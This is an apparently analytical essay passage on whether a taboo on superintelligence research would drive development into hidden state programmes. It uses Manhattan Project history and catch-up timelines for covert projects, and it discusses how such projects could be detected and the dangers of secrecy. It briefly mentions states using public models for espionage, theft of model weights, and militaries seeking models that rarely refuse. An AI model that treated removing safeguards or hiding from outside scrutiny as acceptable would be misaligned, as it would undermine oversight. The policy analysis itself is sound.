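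The wartime atomic projects are the best evidence on how well a government can hide a large scientific programme. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and built towns for them, yet hardly any Americans outside it knew its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a plant in Washington state, but he dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

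Soviet intelligence knew much more than Truman did. Spies in Britain had reported on plans for a bomb by the autumn of 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, later gave Moscow a detailed description of the type dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence in physics journals without help from spies, and he warned Stalin. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by anything, and he expected foreign physicists to respond. In early 1942, as a young air force officer, he looked through American journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no response.

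American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding their papers in 1940 to keep useful results from Germany, so their restraint gave the secret away. With AI, a taboo might make silence harder to interpret, because researchers who had given up dangerous work would stop publishing just as those who had joined a secret project would.

The Soviet Union kept its project better hidden. American intelligence analysts thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and were surprised when an American aircraft collected traces of a Soviet test in August 1949. Both countries hid a large project from the public for years, but the more open country lost its secrets to the other. If this pattern held for AI, China would soon learn of a secret American project, but the United States might not learn of a Chinese one.

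Analysts can now also look for a hidden project by tracking chips and electricity use and by noticing when specialists go missing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance, some of them meant to find covert projects. But many of the methods depend on an international agreement, which a taboo alone would not provide.

### What a hidden project would lose

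Leaving the market to work in secret would put an AI project at a great disadvantage. Customers pay companies for their models and also show them where the models fail. Companies can recruit openly around the world, and their researchers learn from each other's papers. A secret project would have to rely on government funding, recruit people who could pass security checks, and forbid them to discuss their work with most of their colleagues.

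A secret programme would also have fewer advances to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, which means learning from the leader rather than making its own discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and derives the 81 per cent from it, so neither number is a measurement.

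There is some evidence that states rely on public AI today. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*, describes a report in which Anthropic said that Iran's government had used its models to track American warships. Anthropic also said that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to find Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. Both would presumably have preferred an equally good model that an American company could not monitor.

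Theft would save a hidden project much of this trouble. In October American prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer of concealing a recording device in an office where the company held highly confidential meetings. A project that stole the weights of the best public model, or took over the company that owned them, would start at the frontier. A taboo would therefore protect the world less if it were adopted after companies had trained very capable models.

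### How long would it take to catch up?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much time a halt would buy if nobody stole the weights. Suppose the public frontier stops at a model that took a certain amount of computation to train, and that a hidden project can afford only a share *f* of that amount. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen to 1/*g*ᵗ of the original, and the project catches up when that equals *f*. So

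*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

| Yearly gain from better algorithms (*g*) | Project has 2% of the computing power | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.6 years | 5.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |

A state could probably afford and hide a project with 2 per cent of the frontier's computing power. Two per cent of Colossus 2 would be about 22,000 H100s. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and Omaha, that would draw roughly 19 megawatts and cost about a billion dollars. Satellites are best at detecting sites several times that size. A project with half the frontier's computing power would catch up much sooner, but it would cost tens of billions of dollars and be very hard to hide.

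Nobody knows the value of *g* precisely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a central estimate of 3 for the first phase of training. The estimate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on a single scale of capability. It then used three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the training method stayed the same within each family, to measure how much capability rises with computation alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation was multiplied by *e* (about 2.7). The best models had also been improving by 0.297 units a year for reasons other than extra computation. Matching that improvement with computation alone would require multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

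The three families gave very different results, ranging from 1 to 50. A project with 2 per cent of the computing power would catch up in exactly one year at 50, but would never catch up at 1.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what a small project could achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress may result from growth in training computation, which has increased about fourfold a year, because some improvements depend strongly on scale. If so, a hidden project that could not increase its computing power would benefit less from new methods. This is one reason the table includes 1.5, although no study estimates that value.

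A taboo might also lower *g*, the yearly gain, by discouraging the research itself. If *g* fell from 3 to 1.5, the delay for a project with 2 per cent of the computing power would grow from 3.6 years to 9.6. But the same research makes chatbots cheaper, so to lower *g* much, a taboo would have to discourage work that most people consider harmless. A hidden project might also use existing AI systems to look for better methods, which could keep *g* high even if human researchers had moved to other fields.

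More chips would shorten the delay. If a hidden project doubled its computing power every year while *g* was 3, its effective gain would be sixfold a year, and it would catch up in 2.2 years. Similarly, in Gan's model, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that waits two years before cheating needs less than six months, because it has accumulated more computing power by then.

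The formula gives the time a hidden project would need to reach the old public frontier, which may be far short of superintelligence. If it is, the project would have to do the hardest part of the work with a fraction of the resources and nobody ahead of it to learn from.

### Is hidden work more dangerous?

Secrecy keeps out many of the people who might notice a mistake. A state project that caused an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face could keep the victim and investigators quiet. Its employees would also find it hard to warn the public, as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

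At the Manhattan Project's uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, secrecy created a danger. Too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, but many of the people handling it had not been told what it was for, and some were storing it unsafely until a visiting physicist noticed. Richard Feynman later recalled that the army at first resisted explaining the danger to the staff, and that they redesigned their procedures once they were told. In December 1949, the plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as an experiment, which people living downwind learned about in 1986.

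A taboo works partly through the example of people who quit, and a secret programme can suppress such examples. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his decision could not influence theirs. By contrast, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news within days.

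Secret programmes can still take some dangers seriously. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so before testing a bomb they did the calculations and correctly concluded that it could not. But nobody outside the project could have checked their work, and an AI developer can't calculate with anything like the same confidence whether it will keep control of a superintelligence.

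A state laboratory might also be more secure than a company. It could keep its computers off the internet, which would have made the break-in at Hugging Face much harder, and it could better protect its model weights from criminals and other states. But staff could still leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed information about the atomic bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

A secret state programme would also have no customers waiting for the next release, so it might spend longer on testing. That would depend on why the government had started it. A government that hid a project because it feared a rival would probably hurry at least as much as a company.

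Armies may also want different things from a model than safety researchers do. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the American military sought models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they should seldom decline an instruction. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons is not much use to an army. But refusals are one of the safeguards companies build against misuse, and a secret project could remove them without anybody outside knowing.

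A secret project is probably more dangerous than a public one with the same capabilities, though no one knows by how much. Secrecy has security advantages, but a public company could get most of them without hiding its work.

### Compared with what?

Abandoning the taboo would not rule out secret state programmes. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat both began without a taboo driving researchers out of public laboratories. A government that expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence may start a secret project whether or not companies are working on it.

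Without a taboo, such a project could also grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that more computation and better algorithms have together had the same effect as increasing computation more than tenfold each year. If a secret project always had 2 per cent of the frontier's computing power while the frontier kept growing, it would stay less than about 1.7 years behind. If frontier development and the growth of the project's computing power both stopped, the project would need 3.6 years, with *g* at 3, to reach the level where the companies stopped. A taboo might therefore make secret projects more common but slower.

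Suppose, without a taboo, companies have a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence within some period, and secret programmes have a 10 per cent chance. With a taboo, the companies' chance falls to 20 per cent and the secret programmes' chance rises to 25 per cent. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that somebody builds it falls from 55 to 40 per cent, even though the chance that a secret programme does has more than doubled.

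The result depends on how dangerous hidden work is. If a secret superintelligence were twice as likely as a public one to end in disaster, the taboo would not change the overall risk on these numbers, because the added danger from secret programmes would cancel out the reduction in danger from public ones. If it were three times as likely, the taboo would do harm. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that anyone making the displacement argument has to show that secret work would add at least as much danger as the taboo removes, not only that some work would go underground.

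Fear that a taboo has pushed development into secret programmes could also lead states to start them. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders who had signed their proposed agreement might have to weigh the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. With a taboo and no inspectors, leaders would face the same choice with less information. An official who believes that every ban leads to secret work will suspect that a rival already has a secret programme, and may propose one in response.
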